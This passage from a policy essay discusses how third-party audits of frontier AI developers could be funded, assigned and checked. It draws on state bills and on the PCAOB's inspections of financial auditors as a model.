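Koivula and Tlaie want developers to contribute to a shared fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each company would put in about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels they cite ($19 billion to $100 billion). A non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and set criteria for assessors. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

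The proposed fund resembles the central pool in Gujarat, except that a committee would choose the assessors, whereas the researchers in Gujarat chose them at random. The fund would start as a voluntary scheme, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing the founding members together. Its weakness is that a company that disliked its assessor could stop paying, unless a law required contributions.

Under the text of the Illinois bill, each large developer pays a share of the state's cost of administering the Act. Legislators could build a compulsory system on this by letting the agency appoint the auditors and add their fees to what developers pay. The agency would then need staff who could judge which auditors were competent, and developers might object to an official with no technical background choosing who saw their secrets.

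A lighter alternative lets the developer choose its auditor, but only from an approved list. SB 813 takes this approach for companies that volunteer, and allows clients to pay auditors at "reasonable market rates". A legislative commission in Virginia is studying whether to license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Approval can keep out incompetent auditors, but it doesn't solve the problem of who pays. Gujarat's auditors were also certified, and most of their false readings came from firms capable of better work.

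Cost is the least persuasive objection to these schemes, because a $1 million audit would be at most 0.2% of revenue for any company the Illinois Act covers. But the maximum fine for a first failure to have an audit is also $1 million, so a company could skip its first thorough audit and be no worse off financially. It would have to explain itself in public, though, and could be fined up to $3 million the next time.

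Confidentiality is a better objection, particularly to rotation and random assignment. Each new auditor gives more people access to a developer's secrets, and some of them may later work for its rivals. One option is for an outside body to choose from a small panel of security-vetted auditors, which makes the choice somewhat more predictable but limits how many people have access. It also helps if auditors read sensitive material on the developer's premises, as the Illinois text allows.

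The shortage of experts is another reason not to rotate auditors often. A team that has spent a year learning a developer's systems is hard to replace, and a new team may miss problems the old one would have caught. Rotating the lead auditor while keeping some of the technical staff would preserve part of that knowledge.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers now "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Illinois will require an audit, but its law sets no minimum number of days or people and does not require the auditor to test any models.

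### Checking the auditors

Even an independent auditor can do poor work, and the public would have trouble noticing. The United States had this problem with financial auditors, who largely regulated themselves through peer review until the Enron scandal. Congress then gave the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets their standards, the power to inspect them. Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies. It inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund the inspections, so the inspectors don't depend on the audit firms for money.

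Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, often the riskier ones, and read the working papers to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion. In the 2024 inspections, they found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% the year before. Because inspectors often choose riskier audits, the rate for all audits is probably lower. The company's accounts may be correct even when the audit is deficient, since a deficiency means only that the auditor had not done enough to know.

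Some evidence suggests that inspection improves audits. Some countries did not let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, so Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, could compare foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Those the PCAOB could inspect reported more material weaknesses and more doubts about whether clients would survive. But auditors can cheat on inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review and revised some of the working papers.

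California comes closest to this model for AI auditors. Under AB 1405, the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate registered auditors and remove them. Accountants can be exempt from some requirements because their own licensing board already regulates them. But the official digest describes investigations of alleged violations, not routine inspections, and outsiders who never see the working papers are unlikely to know when to complain. The agency estimated that even a simpler version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

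Illinois has no equivalent inspector to check auditors' work. Its auditors must sign their reports, name the people involved, explain their methods and disclose conflicts of interest, which would help an inspector if the state appointed one. But the inspector would also need the auditors' working papers, which could contain very little because the developer may restrict note-taking and copying. The state could fix this while protecting the developer's secrets by requiring auditors to keep full notes in a locked archive at the developer's offices that only a state inspector could open.

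Inspectors would also need to understand frontier models, and hiring people with that expertise would leave fewer to do the audits. But with only a handful of audits a year, a small team could re-perform one important control test from every audit, whereas the PCAOB can inspect only a small share of the audits it oversees.
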